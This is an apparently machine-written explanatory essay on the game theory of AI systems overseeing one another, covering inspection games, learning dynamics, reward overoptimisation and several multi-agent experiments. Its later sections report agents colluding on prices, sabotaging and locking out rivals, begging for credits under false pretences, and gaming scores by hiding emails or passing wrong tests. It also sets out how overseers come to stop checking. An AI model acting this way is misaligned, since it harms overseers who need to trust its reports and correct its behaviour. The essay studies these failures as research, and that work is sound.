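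Their mathematical analysis of a simplified version helps explain why. With the metanorm, under which agents also punish those who don't punish, the group has two stable states. In one, agents almost never defect and always punish, and in the other they always defect and never punish. Without the metanorm, only the second is stable, so adding the metanorm makes a good outcome possible but doesn't remove the bad one. Stable here means stable against a single agent that behaves differently. This is not quite the definition of a Nash equilibrium, but the problem for prediction is similar.

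The good state also depends on the payoffs in ways that are hard to guess. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both the cost and the penalty for metanorm punishment by ten, the good state disappeared and the norm soon collapsed. When they instead raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost every run, because agents defected often enough for others to notice who failed to punish. With a smaller gain, defection could become so rare that agents stopped punishing without anyone noticing. An AI overseer that rarely encounters a fault could likewise stop checking unnoticed, which is a reason to regularly plant faults in the work it checks.

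Axelrod's model also avoids the need for an endless series of punishments, each enforcing the one before. It gives each agent a single level of vengefulness that governs how often it punishes both defectors and agents that don't punish them. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm unlikely to last if these two kinds of punishment weren't linked, because agents that obeyed the norm but left others to enforce it would then do best. In AI systems, training might not link them. An overseer rewarded for reporting bad code may not have learned to report another overseer for skipping its checks.

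### What repetition adds

Bianco's point that the players meet repeatedly applies to mutual oversight, where the same systems may check each other thousands of times. But repetition makes prediction harder, because of a result known as the folk theorem. Suppose some pattern of actions over many rounds gives each player a higher average payoff than it could guarantee itself if the others did their best to hold its payoff down. If the players care enough about the future and can see what the others did, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those average payoffs. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published a well-known version of the theorem in 1986.

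The inspection game shows how bad such an equilibrium can be. Suppose the worker cheats in every round and the overseer inspects every fifth round. The worker gains 4 in each of the first four rounds and loses 12 in the fifth, an average of 0.8 per round. The overseer earns 5 − 1 = 4 in the fifth round and 0 in the others, which also averages 0.8. Both do better than in the single-round equilibrium, where each averages 0. If either departs from the pattern, such as when the overseer makes an extra inspection, they return to the single-round equilibrium for good.

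That threat is enough to sustain the pattern, even if each round counts only 0.95 times as much as the one before. The worker accepts a penalty every fifth round because it can cheat undetected in the other four. An overseer that made an extra inspection would gain 4 at once but lose all its later earnings. Undetected cheating now occurs in 80 per cent of rounds instead of 15 per cent. A developer who looked only at the inspection log might be reassured, because every inspection finds a fault and leads to a sanction.

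The overseer could also inspect every tenth round, or at any other rate below a quarter, and patient enough players could sustain that. Every equilibrium with these payoffs includes some cheating, because an overseer rewarded only for catches has no reason to inspect a worker that never cheats. The folk theorem gives no probabilities, so it doesn't imply that the worst patterns are likely, but it does make "the systems will reach an equilibrium" a very weak prediction about systems that interact for a long time.

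*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses theory and experiments on existing models to examine whether reasoning language models approach Nash-equilibrium play in repeated games. Some of the test games have both a non-cooperative equilibrium, in which both players repeat the same selfish choice, and a cooperative one sustained by temporary punishments. In such a game, a developer who knew that two agents would reach an equilibrium still would not know whether they would cooperate.

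### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Nash proved that an equilibrium exists, but a forecaster still has to find one. This can be like looking for a dead end in an enormous maze of one-way corridors, where each room has at most one way in and one way out. You start in a room with only a way out and can never return to a room you have visited, so you must eventually reach a dead end. But the maze may have so many rooms that walking through it would take longer than the age of the universe, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such maze.

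Computer scientists call the class of problems with this kind of guaranteed solution PPAD. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in this class. Their proof first covered games with four or more players, and other proofs soon covered three, as *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) describes. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then extended the result to two players. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) reports that finding an approximate equilibrium, where a player could still gain a little by changing its strategy, is also hard if the allowed gain must shrink steadily as the number of strategies grows.

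A developer may be unable to calculate an equilibrium of a large oversight game. The AI systems may be unable to find one either, in which case there is less reason to expect them to reach one. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that if the existence of equilibria is relevant to debates about markets, so is the difficulty of finding them. The same applies to arguments for mutual oversight that assume the systems will settle into an equilibrium.

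However, the theorem is about the worst case. It rules out a method that is fast on every game, unless fast methods exist for all PPAD problems, which most researchers doubt but nobody has disproved. The proof uses games built so that their equilibria simulate a computer circuit step by step, and an oversight game may look nothing like them. The small games in this section can be solved with a few lines of algebra. Fast methods also exist for two-player zero-sum games, which include debate if the developer can list the debaters' strategies.

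Size may be a bigger practical obstacle than worst-case hardness. If ten systems each have only four strategies, as in the two-way version of the opening example, there are more than a million combinations. A full description of the game needs ten payoffs for each combination, one per system. Systems that write software have far more than four strategies.

### Payoffs that nobody can read

All these calculations start from known payoffs. An economist studying a tax inspector can at least look up the inspector's salary. The developer of an AI system knows what it rewarded in training, but the system's payoffs are whatever aims and habits that training produced. Those are encoded in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet identify them by examining the weights.

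Small errors in the payoffs can change which equilibria exist. In the game where two systems watch each other, suppose training has made each system prefer saving effort, so that not watching while the other watches is worth 4 instead of 0. Each system then does better by not watching, whatever the other does. The good equilibrium, in which both watch, no longer exists, although the developer's payoff table still shows it.

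Game theorists can handle unknown payoffs, but their methods require other knowledge. Tsebelis noted that if each player knows only its own payoffs, and the uncertainty about the other's is small, behaviour in the inspection game stays close to the equilibrium he had calculated. This is reassuring when a developer has a rough idea of the systems' aims, but it helps much less when the developer doesn't know what kinds of aims are possible or how likely each is.

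A developer also cannot simply infer the systems' payoffs from their behaviour. If a worker in the inspection game cheats on 20 per cent of jobs, and both systems are in equilibrium, the developer can infer that the burden of an inspection to the overseer is a fifth of the value of a catch. The cheating rate does not reveal the worker's own payoffs. The inspection rate reveals only the ratio of the worker's gain from cheating to its loss from being caught. Whether the systems have reached equilibrium is also part of what the developer wants to find out.

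Researchers can tell a language model what the payoffs are. For example, *M3-BENCH* (2026), a collection of 24 games for testing AI agents, includes an inspection game in which the gain from a violation is 4, the fine is 6 and an inspection costs 1. But the model may not act on the stated numbers alone. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten leaves its equilibria unchanged, so if agents respond to the change, something besides the stated game is influencing them. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) varies the size of the payoffs to test whether agents respond, and whether the response depends on the model or the language of the conversation.

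Details that a designer leaves unstated can matter as much. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents based on a language model could switch between several strategies for cooperating and punishing. When the researchers didn't specify how costly punishments were, the defecting strategy took over by the second round of switching in one set-up. The researchers suggest that the punishments the model chose were too weak to deter defection. In another set-up, all the agents adopted a single rival strategy under one set of specified costs, but kept moving between two strategies with equal payoffs under a different set.

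### Ruling out the bad equilibria

Designers arguably don't need to predict which equilibrium will occur, as long as every possible one is safe. The earlier penalty on disagreement between two agents with opposite biases worked this way, by leaving only one equilibrium. The game between the two watchers can be fixed just as simply. If the developer adds 2 to each system's payoff whenever it watches, watching alone brings 1 instead of −1, and watching together brings 5. Not watching still brings 0, so each system does better by watching, regardless of what it expects the other to do, and the bad equilibrium in which neither watches disappears.

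This also answers part of the objection about unknown payoffs, because the developer only needs to know a limit on them. If a system loses between 1 and 4 by watching alone, a reward of 5 is enough. But the reward has to depend on real watching, since an overseer might otherwise collect it by pretending to watch.

Checking that no bad equilibrium remains can be very difficult in a complicated game. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties is NP-hard, even with two players in identical positions. Computer scientists have tried for decades to solve many NP-hard problems quickly, without success. So ruling out bad equilibria is not, in general, easier than finding one equilibrium. But this is another worst-case result, and designers can choose simple games. When one strategy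 is best whatever the others do, as in the game with the payment for watching, designers can confirm that by comparing a few numbers.

Repetition is a more awkward problem, because a bad equilibrium that the payment eliminates in a single round can return when the game is repeated. Suppose the two systems watch only in every second round, and each will stop watching for good if the other ever watches out of turn. With the payment of 2, each gets an average of 2.5 per round. A system that watched out of turn would gain 1 immediately, but after that it could get only 1 per round, by watching alone. If both care enough about the future, neither departs from the pattern, even though both would be better off watching in every round. Two systems seem unlikely to settle on this arrangement, and some measures against collusion, such as changing partners often, would make it harder. But an analysis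 of one round would not reveal that it was possible.

The reply is strongest where the developer does not leave some decisions to the systems. In the inspection game, suppose a simple program chooses 30 per cent of jobs for a thorough inspection, and the worker knows it. With a penalty of 12, cheating lowers the worker's average payoff if its gain from cheating unseen is below about 5.1 (12 × 0.3/0.7). A worker that would gain 4 therefore never cheats, and the developer doesn't have to predict how an overseer will choose.

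But if the true gain is 6, the same worker does best by cheating on every job. The developer can allow for such errors with a higher inspection rate or a larger penalty, but it needs an upper limit on what the worker could gain. The developer can plausibly set that limit for a system whose only goal is training reward, because the developer controls the reward. Setting it is much harder for a system with a goal outside the task, because losing reward may do little to deter it.

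## Why learning systems may not settle, or may settle differently each time

If AI systems that oversee one another reach an equilibrium, they do so by learning, while the systems they watch are also learning. Developers also retrain the systems and replace them with more capable ones. To predict the outcome, a developer needs to know how the systems' behaviour will change from what it is now, and whether it will ever settle.

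### Circling around the equilibrium

At the equilibrium of the inspection game, the worker cheated on 20 per cent of jobs and the overseer inspected 25 per cent. Suppose that after every round of training, each system does a little more of whatever currently has the higher payoff. Cheating has the higher payoff when the overseer inspects less than 25 per cent of jobs, and inspecting does when the worker cheats on more than 20 per cent.

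Suppose the worker starts by cheating on 30 per cent of jobs, while the overseer inspects 25 per cent. Inspecting is worthwhile, so inspections rise, and cheating then falls. Once cheating drops below 20 per cent, inspections fall too. When they drop below 25 per cent, cheating becomes worthwhile again and the cycle repeats.

If both systems adjust at the same speed and in tiny steps, they repeat the same loop for ever. Cheating swings between 10 and 30 per cent of jobs, and inspection between about 19 and 31 per cent. Undetected cheating averages 15 per cent of jobs over the loop, the same as at the equilibrium, but it ranges from 7.5 to 23 per cent, so a developer that measured it only once could be badly misled.

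With larger steps, the systems move away from the equilibrium. If each changes its rate by 1 percentage point for every point of difference in payoffs, a loop takes about 70 rounds and ends a third wider than it began. It widens because each system reacts to what the other did in the previous round and so overshoots. In the third loop, cheating falls to zero, but inspections then fall until cheating pays again. Cheating then keeps swinging between zero and about 43 per cent. With steps a tenth as large, each loop widens by only 3 per cent. A developer that retrains its models in a few big jumps might therefore see wider swings than one that adjusts them continuously.

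*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that several standard learning rules also fail to settle in zero-sum games such as debate, although others do settle.

### When the starting point decides the end

In the game where two systems watch each other, learning does settle, but the outcome depends on the starting point. Suppose the systems in a large population meet in random pairs and gradually switch to whichever choice gives them a better result. As before, watching is the better choice when more than 25 per cent of them watch. If the share starts above 25 per cent, it rises until all of them watch, and if it starts below, it falls to zero. The starting points that lead to the same final state form its basin of attraction, and 25 per cent is the tipping point between the two basins.

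Now suppose that a system loses 3 by watching alone, instead of 1. If a share *x* of the population watches, watching earns 3*x* − 3(1 − *x*) = 6*x* − 3 on average, against 0 for not watching, so the tipping point rises to 50 per cent. A population with 40 per cent watchers, which would have ended with all of them watching, now ends with none. Growing capability could cause such a change, because an overseer wastes more effort by checking alone if systems start producing longer and subtler work. The systems' behaviour need not change abruptly when the tipping point rises past the current share of watchers.

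The effect of a higher cost also depends on when it comes and how long it lasts. If all the systems already watch, it makes no difference, because none of them ever watches alone. Even with only 95 per cent watching, the cost of watching alone would have to exceed 57 before not watching had the higher payoff. Now suppose that only 40 per cent watch, and that this share changes each round by 10 percentage points for every point of difference in payoffs. It falls to 34 per cent after one round and 24 per cent after two. The share recovers if the developer brings the cost back down to 1 after the first round, but not after the second, because 24 per cent is below even the original tipping point.

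Identical arrangements can also end differently by chance. Suppose each of ten systems independently has a 40 per cent chance of starting as a watcher, and all then respond to the share of watchers in the group. With the original cost of 1, the group needs at least three watchers to start above the tipping point. About one group in six starts with two or fewer and ends with none, while the rest end with everyone watching. A developer that tried the arrangement five times would have a 40 per cent chance of seeing it succeed every time.

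### Is there a learning rule that always works?

A better learning rule may not avoid these problems. In fictitious play, an old learning rule, each player records how often its opponent has chosen each option and plays the best response to that record. In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley described a two-player game, with three options for each player, in which fictitious play cycles for ever. The players stay at each stage of the cycle longer than they did the time before, so even the averages of how often they have chosen each option never settle.

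Shapley's result was the first of several about players that adjust to improve their payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied uncoupled rules, under which a player's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no such rule is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The difficulty therefore comes from what players know, however sensibly they adjust.

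One of their examples has three players in a ring, each choosing between two options. Player 1 scores by choosing differently from player 2, player 2 by choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 by choosing differently from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each option half the time. A slight change to player 3's payoffs can move the equilibrium so that player 1 chooses its first option 51 per cent of the time while the others stay at 50. A rule that always reaches equilibrium must leave player 1 at 51 per cent in this new game. But player 1 doesn't know player 3's payoffs and can't tell the two games apart, so it must also stay at 51 per cent in the original game, where it should return to 50. The same argument applies to the other players. Since no player corrects its own drift, some small disturbances near the equilibrium grow.

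The restriction on knowledge fits AI systems well, because each learns from its own reward. The theorem also assumes that players adjust smoothly, never act at random and respond only to the current state of play, which fits AI systems less well. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, later found that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds are almost certain to reach an equilibrium without mixed strategies, if the game has one. AI training involves chance, and many AI agents have some memory. But the inspection game has no equilibrium of this kind. The watching game has two, and a developer could not use the result to predict which one the systems would reach. The result also sets no limit on how long the search takes.

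Milionis and colleagues asked whether any rule could succeed if players could use everyone's payoffs. They again assumed that players adjust their strategies smoothly, without randomness or memory. Their main example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The possible combinations of strategies form a solid shape, like a lump of clay, and no smooth movement can press a solid lump into a ring without tearing it. So under any rule, some starting points do not lead to the equilibria in the way that Milionis and colleagues require. They also found games in which no such rule converges even to approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than about 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, by changing its strategy.

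Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the result about exact equilibria depends on a numerical coincidence in the payoffs that almost no games have, and on a very demanding definition of convergence. In games without the coincidence, a learning rule can succeed by choosing an equilibrium and heading straight for it. But the players need to know where the equilibrium is before they can take the first step, so they still have to find one. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if every step of an always-successful rule were quick to calculate, there would also be a fast method for finding equilibria. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found such a rule.

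Like the hardness results, these theorems are about the worst case, so it helps to know how often learning settles in games that weren't picked for their difficulty.

### Chaos in games with many players

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves and let the players learn from experience. Some pairs settled on fixed strategies. Other pairs' strategies cycled or changed chaotically, without a regular pattern.

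*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended this to larger groups. Its players all use the same learning rule. Each keeps a score for every action, based on what that action would have earned in past rounds, and chooses high-scoring actions more often. The setting *α* controls how fast old rounds fade from the scores, and *β* controls how strongly the scores influence choices.

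When players forget quickly or respond weakly to their scores, so that *α*/*β* is large, they converge to a single stable state from any starting point. When they have long memories, players with common interests reach one of several stable states, as in the watching game, while the behavior of players with opposed interests usually becomes chaotic. Mutual oversight probably involves both common and opposed interests, since overseers may share an interest in the system working while a worker and its overseer have different goals.

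More players make stability harder. Sanders and colleagues calculate that if the players' payoffs are unrelated, a group of *p* players settles in a single state only when *α*/*β* is above about √(*e*(*p* − 1)), where *e* is about 2.72. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten. A developer could try to stay above it by making the systems respond less to experience. But systems that hardly respond to payoffs choose almost at random, so this stability would not make them good overseers.

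Some simulated groups looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled. In the most irregular cases, players went for long periods almost never using certain actions and then used them often. An overseer that behaved this way could pass months of tests before it began to do something the tests had never recorded.

The calculation assumes a very large number of possible actions. Sanders and colleagues could check it only in small simulations, such as five players with four actions each, where its predictions matched the results less closely. They studied one family of learning rules and drew the payoffs at random, whereas a developer can choose simple games and design the rewards. Their results are a good reason not to assume a large group will settle by default, but they do not show how likely any real arrangement is to settle.

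### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has applied this way of thinking to AI development as a whole. It uses a mathematical model to study whether the AI systems that help build the next generation will remain mostly cooperative with human oversight.

The model divides the AI work that goes into building new AI into a cooperative share and an uncooperative share, which starts at 5 per cent. Each share tends to reproduce itself in the next generation. About 6 per cent of what people and cooperative systems produce is also uncooperative by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. A stock of monitoring, *m*, counters this and includes all the tools and fixes for known kinds of misbehaviour. Another stock, *e*, measures everything that makes misbehaviour hard to see, including deliberate evasion and the growing complexity of AI systems. Developers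 can observe a fraction *m*/(*m* + *e*) of misbehaviour, initially one half. They can correct only what they have both observed and learned to fix, initially a little over a quarter of all misbehaviour.

These quantities form a feedback loop. Cooperative systems add to *m* and uncooperative ones add to *e*. EleutherAI assumes that the uncooperative systems are twice as productive at this. If their share grows, developers observe and correct less of the misbehaviour, so the share grows further. The model measures time by the growth of AI work, so the speed of AI progress changes when each event happens but not the path.

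With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent. At that point, about 30 of every 100 units of new AI work would be uncooperative if nobody intervened, 25 from reproduction and 5 from leakage. Developers now observe only about a third of misbehaviour, and their fixes catch 19 per cent of those 30 units, which leaves 24. They discard some of the work they catch, which reduces the total to 96, so the uncooperative share stays at 24 out of 96, or 25 per cent.

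This final state depends heavily on the estimates. Halving the leakage, tripling the monitoring effort or fixing known problems six times as fast would be enough to keep the uncooperative share below 10 per cent, the level EleutherAI treats as high-risk. If problems were fixed somewhat more slowly than estimated, uncooperative systems would take over completely. When EleutherAI drew the most uncertain quantities at random, the uncooperative share stayed below 10 per cent in 35 per cent of the simulated futures. That figure fell to between 20 and 29 per cent when the rates of reproduction and leakage also fluctuated over time, because a temporary advantage for uncooperative systems could do lasting damage.

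In the central case, unlike in the watching game, the uncooperative share rises towards the same 25 per cent even if it starts lower. To change that outcome, developers would have to change the rates themselves, because a single successful round of training would not be enough.

EleutherAI also tested whether observed misbehaviour could serve as an early warning. It compared the rate today with the rate at the point when AI systems contribute as much as people to building new AI. Where the later rate was no higher, 60 per cent of the simulated futures ended well, compared with 29 per cent where it was higher. But for every good path there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within 2 percentage points of the good path's indefinitely, so a low rate could not prove that development was on a safe path.

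The model cannot show how likely any of these outcomes is. EleutherAI assumed that evasion is twice as productive as monitoring, but had no strong reason for that figure and says that a factor of ten would also be plausible. The model treats all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, although most misbehaviour today is not. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5 per cent. The model also leaves out false alarms and any change of policy, and EleutherAI considers it less informative when the uncooperative share is above 10 per cent, where the central forecast lies. It is more useful for identifying what to measure, such as how much misbehaviour newer audits reveal in older models.

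### Five simulated worlds

Experiments can show whether groups of language models end up in different states. If the same models, under the same rules, reach different states in repeated runs and stay in them, the arrangement probably has several stable outcomes. Differences between groups made up of different models may only reflect the tendencies of those models.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days with ten AI agents in each. The agents had the same roles, resources, tools and rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson. They could file complaints and vote on proposals to change the rules or punish one another. An agent died if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it. Four of the towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

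| Town | Agents alive at the end | Voting | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | None |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Few proposals | Rapid violence and arson |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate | Rose steadily throughout |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes cast | Few |
| Mixed | 3 | Most active, often divided | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

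The Claude town had no crime, but it had the most confirmed cases of deception, 18. In nearly all of them, an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none while holding some. The town's 98 per cent approval rate also falls in the range that Akkil and colleagues associate with rubber-stamping, though they note that the agents took part actively.

These results are good evidence that the choice of model matters, but weak evidence that any one group has several equilibria. Akkil and colleagues changed the models and kept the starting conditions the same. To find several basins of attraction, they would have had to keep the models the same and change the starting conditions. They ran each town several times and report that its general character stayed the same, which makes it less likely that the differences between towns were due to chance. But a few repeats could easily miss a rarer outcome,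 as the example of the ten watchers shows. Fifteen days is also too short to establish that the surviving towns had reached a final state.

The mixed town comes closer to testing how systems influence one another. Crimes made up 0.4 per cent of the Grok agents' actions there, compared with 4.6 per cent in the all-Grok town. That fall is large enough to suggest that an agent's companions affect its behaviour, although the mixed town had only three Grok agents. Among Claude agents, the share rose from zero to 0.04 per cent, which amounts to three crimes in more than 8,000 actions.

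### Conformity, collusion and conflict among copies of Claude

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents running on the same model often made the same choice without needing to. In one group of 30, 18 gave their branch of a shared software project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

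Conformity makes tipping points more dangerous. In the example of the ten watchers, independent choices put about one group in six below the tipping point. If the ten were copies that all made the same choice, still with a 40 per cent chance of watching, 60 per cent of groups would start with no watchers. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

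Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a market where each tried to maximise its own profit and all had the same costs. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public price list. This resembles the equilibria that the folk theorem allows in repeated games, in which the threat of a price war keeps everyone's prices high. But agents that just copied the listed prices would produce the same pattern without any such threat, so to confirm that the threat exists, a researcher would have to make one agent undercut the rest and see whether it ended up worse off.

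The experiment on conflict is the most informative about final states, because Anthropic repeated it 120 times with each model. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work. Some groups agreed to a truce. In others, one agent locked out its rivals, or all but one gave up. Some were still fighting when the run ended after four hours.

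With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98 per cent of groups ended in a truce, so a group's final state can be highly predictable even when its members start with incompatible orders. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most groups ended in a lockout or never settled. Because runs of the same model differed only by chance, the older models' results show that chance alone can lead identical groups to different outcomes.

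However, not all of these endings are equilibria. A locked-out agent cannot act, even if it would gain by acting. The groups that were still fighting might have been repeating a cycle, or might have settled within another hour. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, but the agents later reversed this and agreed to a truce, so an observer who stopped watching at the lockout would have recorded the wrong ending.

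## How overseers can earn reward without overseeing

Learning moves each system towards whatever earns the most reward, whether or not the systems ever reach an equilibrium. A developer can seldom reward good oversight directly, because it would have to know which work was faulty, and it needs an overseer most when it doesn't know. It has to reward something measurable instead, such as the number of reports that people confirm. An overseer can game this reward by scoring well on the measure without overseeing well, and a group of systems could reach an equilibrium in which they all do this.

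### How the score and the goal come apart

Suppose a developer wants an overseer that finds serious faults in code. The developer can't count the faults the overseer misses, so it rewards the number of comments that a human reviewer marks as useful. At first, training leads the overseer to find more faults, because that is the easiest way to earn more marks. After it has found all the faults it can, the overseer can still raise its score by splitting one fault into five comments or by complaining about spelling, which makes the reviews worse.

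In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer and then score other models in training. Because human judgements were expensive, they used one large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

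The simplest form of optimisation they tested was to generate *n* answers and keep the one the proxy scored highest. The gain in the gold score then followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. As an illustration, take *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.4. The gold score is then highest when the proxy picks the best of about 12 answers. Picking the best of about 1,400 is no better than taking the first answer that comes.

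Larger proxies and more preference data improved the results. A larger language model did not over-optimise noticeably more, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40 per cent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

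Under mutual oversight, a worker can learn to satisfy its overseer while the overseer learns to satisfy whatever measures its own performance.

### When it pays to report

An overseer rewarded for accuracy may learn to approve everything if harmful acts are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 acts are harmful. An overseer that approves them all without checking is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An overseer that checks them, catching 90 per cent of the harmful acts and raising false alarms on 1 per cent of the harmless ones, is right only 99.0 per cent of the time. Only 9 of its roughly 109 reports are correct, so the people who read them may lose patience.

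Rewarding reports encourages overseers to report acts that are probably harmless. Suppose a report earns 10 points if people confirm it and loses 1 if they don't. An overseer that thinks an act is harmful with probability *p* expects 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1 points from reporting it, so it gains on average by reporting any act it thinks has more than a 1/11 (about 9 per cent) chance of being harmful. With a reward *R* and a penalty *c*, the threshold is *c*/(*R* + *c*). If there is no penalty for unconfirmed reports, the threshold is zero, and the overseer gains on average by reporting any act that has some chance of being harmful.

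The table shows what three strategies earn over the 10,000 acts when each confirmed report is worth 10 points.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Points, penalty of 1 | Points, penalty of 0.1 | Points, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check, and report every alarm | 99.0% | −10 | 80 | 90 |
| Report everything | 0.1% | −9,890 | −899 | 100 |

With a penalty of 1, the overseer that checks earns less than one that approves everything, because only 8 per cent of its alarms are right and it needs 9 per cent to break even. It could still earn more if it could tell which alarms were more likely to be right and raised only those. With a penalty of 0.1, honest checking is the best of the three strategies.

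But the right penalty depends on how common harm is. If oversight reduces harmful acts from 10 to 1, the same overseer earns about 9 points for correct reports and loses 10 for false ones, even with the smaller penalty. It would then earn more by approving everything, and harmful acts could become common again. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep adjusting the penalty to the true rate of harm, which it may know only from the overseer's reports.

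The threshold also rises if people fail to confirm correct reports. If they confirm only half, an overseer gains by reporting only above 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Subtle faults are the hardest to confirm, so an overseer can learn to report obvious faults and ignore the ones people most need help with.

### Paying critics by results

A developer could instead reward a critic for what happens to the work it criticises. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Critique-RL* with school-level mathematics problems. A fixed model answered each problem, read the critique and answered again. When the critic earned reward for a correct final answer, or for an improvement on the first answer, it became too approving, preserving right answers but doing little to correct wrong ones. Another rule gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and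 it made the critic too ready to object.

A rough calculation shows why the last rule favours objections. Suppose an objection turns a wrong answer right half the time and a right answer wrong half the time. Under this rule, objecting gains 0.5 on average if the answer was wrong and loses 0.1 if it was right, so it raises the critic's expected reward whenever the critic thinks the chance of a wrong answer is above 1/6. If only the final answer counts, the threshold is 1/2. Rewarding improvement also gives a threshold of 1/2, because the critic can't change the first answer.

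Xi and colleagues did better by first rewarding the critic only for correct verdicts, then rewarding it for both correct verdicts and the final answer. With one model, this improved results by about 9 per cent on the kinds of task used in training and 6 per cent on others. But the method needs problems with known answers.

*ReCrit* (2026) instead adjusts the reward for each outcome. A model gains 1 for correcting a wrong solution, loses 1 for spoiling a right one, gains 0.6 for keeping a right one and loses 0.1 for leaving a wrong one wrong. With the same even odds as before, a change raises the expected reward only if the solution is more than 59 per cent likely to be wrong. Raising the 0.1 penalty to 1 would lower that threshold to 44 per cent. This fits the stated reason for keeping the penalty small, which is that a heavy one could teach the model to revise answers blindly.

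### Pleasing peers and judges

Systems have a reason to trade high ratings when each is rewarded for the ratings it receives but not for the accuracy of the ratings it gives. Whether such a deal lasts depends on the risks of discovery and betrayal described earlier.

Making the systems compete for a fixed reward removes that reason but gives each one an incentive to mark the others down. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) warns that agents rewarded for their share of a joint result may exaggerate their contributions, or disguise them so that others can't take the credit. Competing systems can also still make deals with each other. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, Claude formed illegal cartels after Anthropic had trained it to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared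 when Anthropic left this training out of a later model.

A critic rewarded according to a judge's ratings can learn to write whatever the judge rates highly, such as the increasingly long objections in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment. CriticGPT, an early OpenAI critic for computer code, had the same weakness. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it on paid contractors' ratings in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, judges preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. Longer critiques covered more of the real problems but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints.

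To make the ratings more reliable, McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant a subtle bug in most of the training examples before rating the critiques, so the contractors knew at least one fault that a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed with one another less on unmodified examples, and training on those examples produced worse critics. Even with a planted bug, contractors still had to judge whether the critic's other complaints were real.

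### Gaming in eight test settings

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested how often models game a score when they get the chance. They counted an action as gaming if it scored highly but was not what the developers or users intended.

| Setting | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link less often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
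| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file was empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommended a better email assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to meet a quota |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expected a wrong result |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, facts | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader was said to favour |
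| Multiple choice, actions | Choosing a misaligned action that earned a high reward |

Every leading model tested gamed the score at least occasionally in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. These models are now old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

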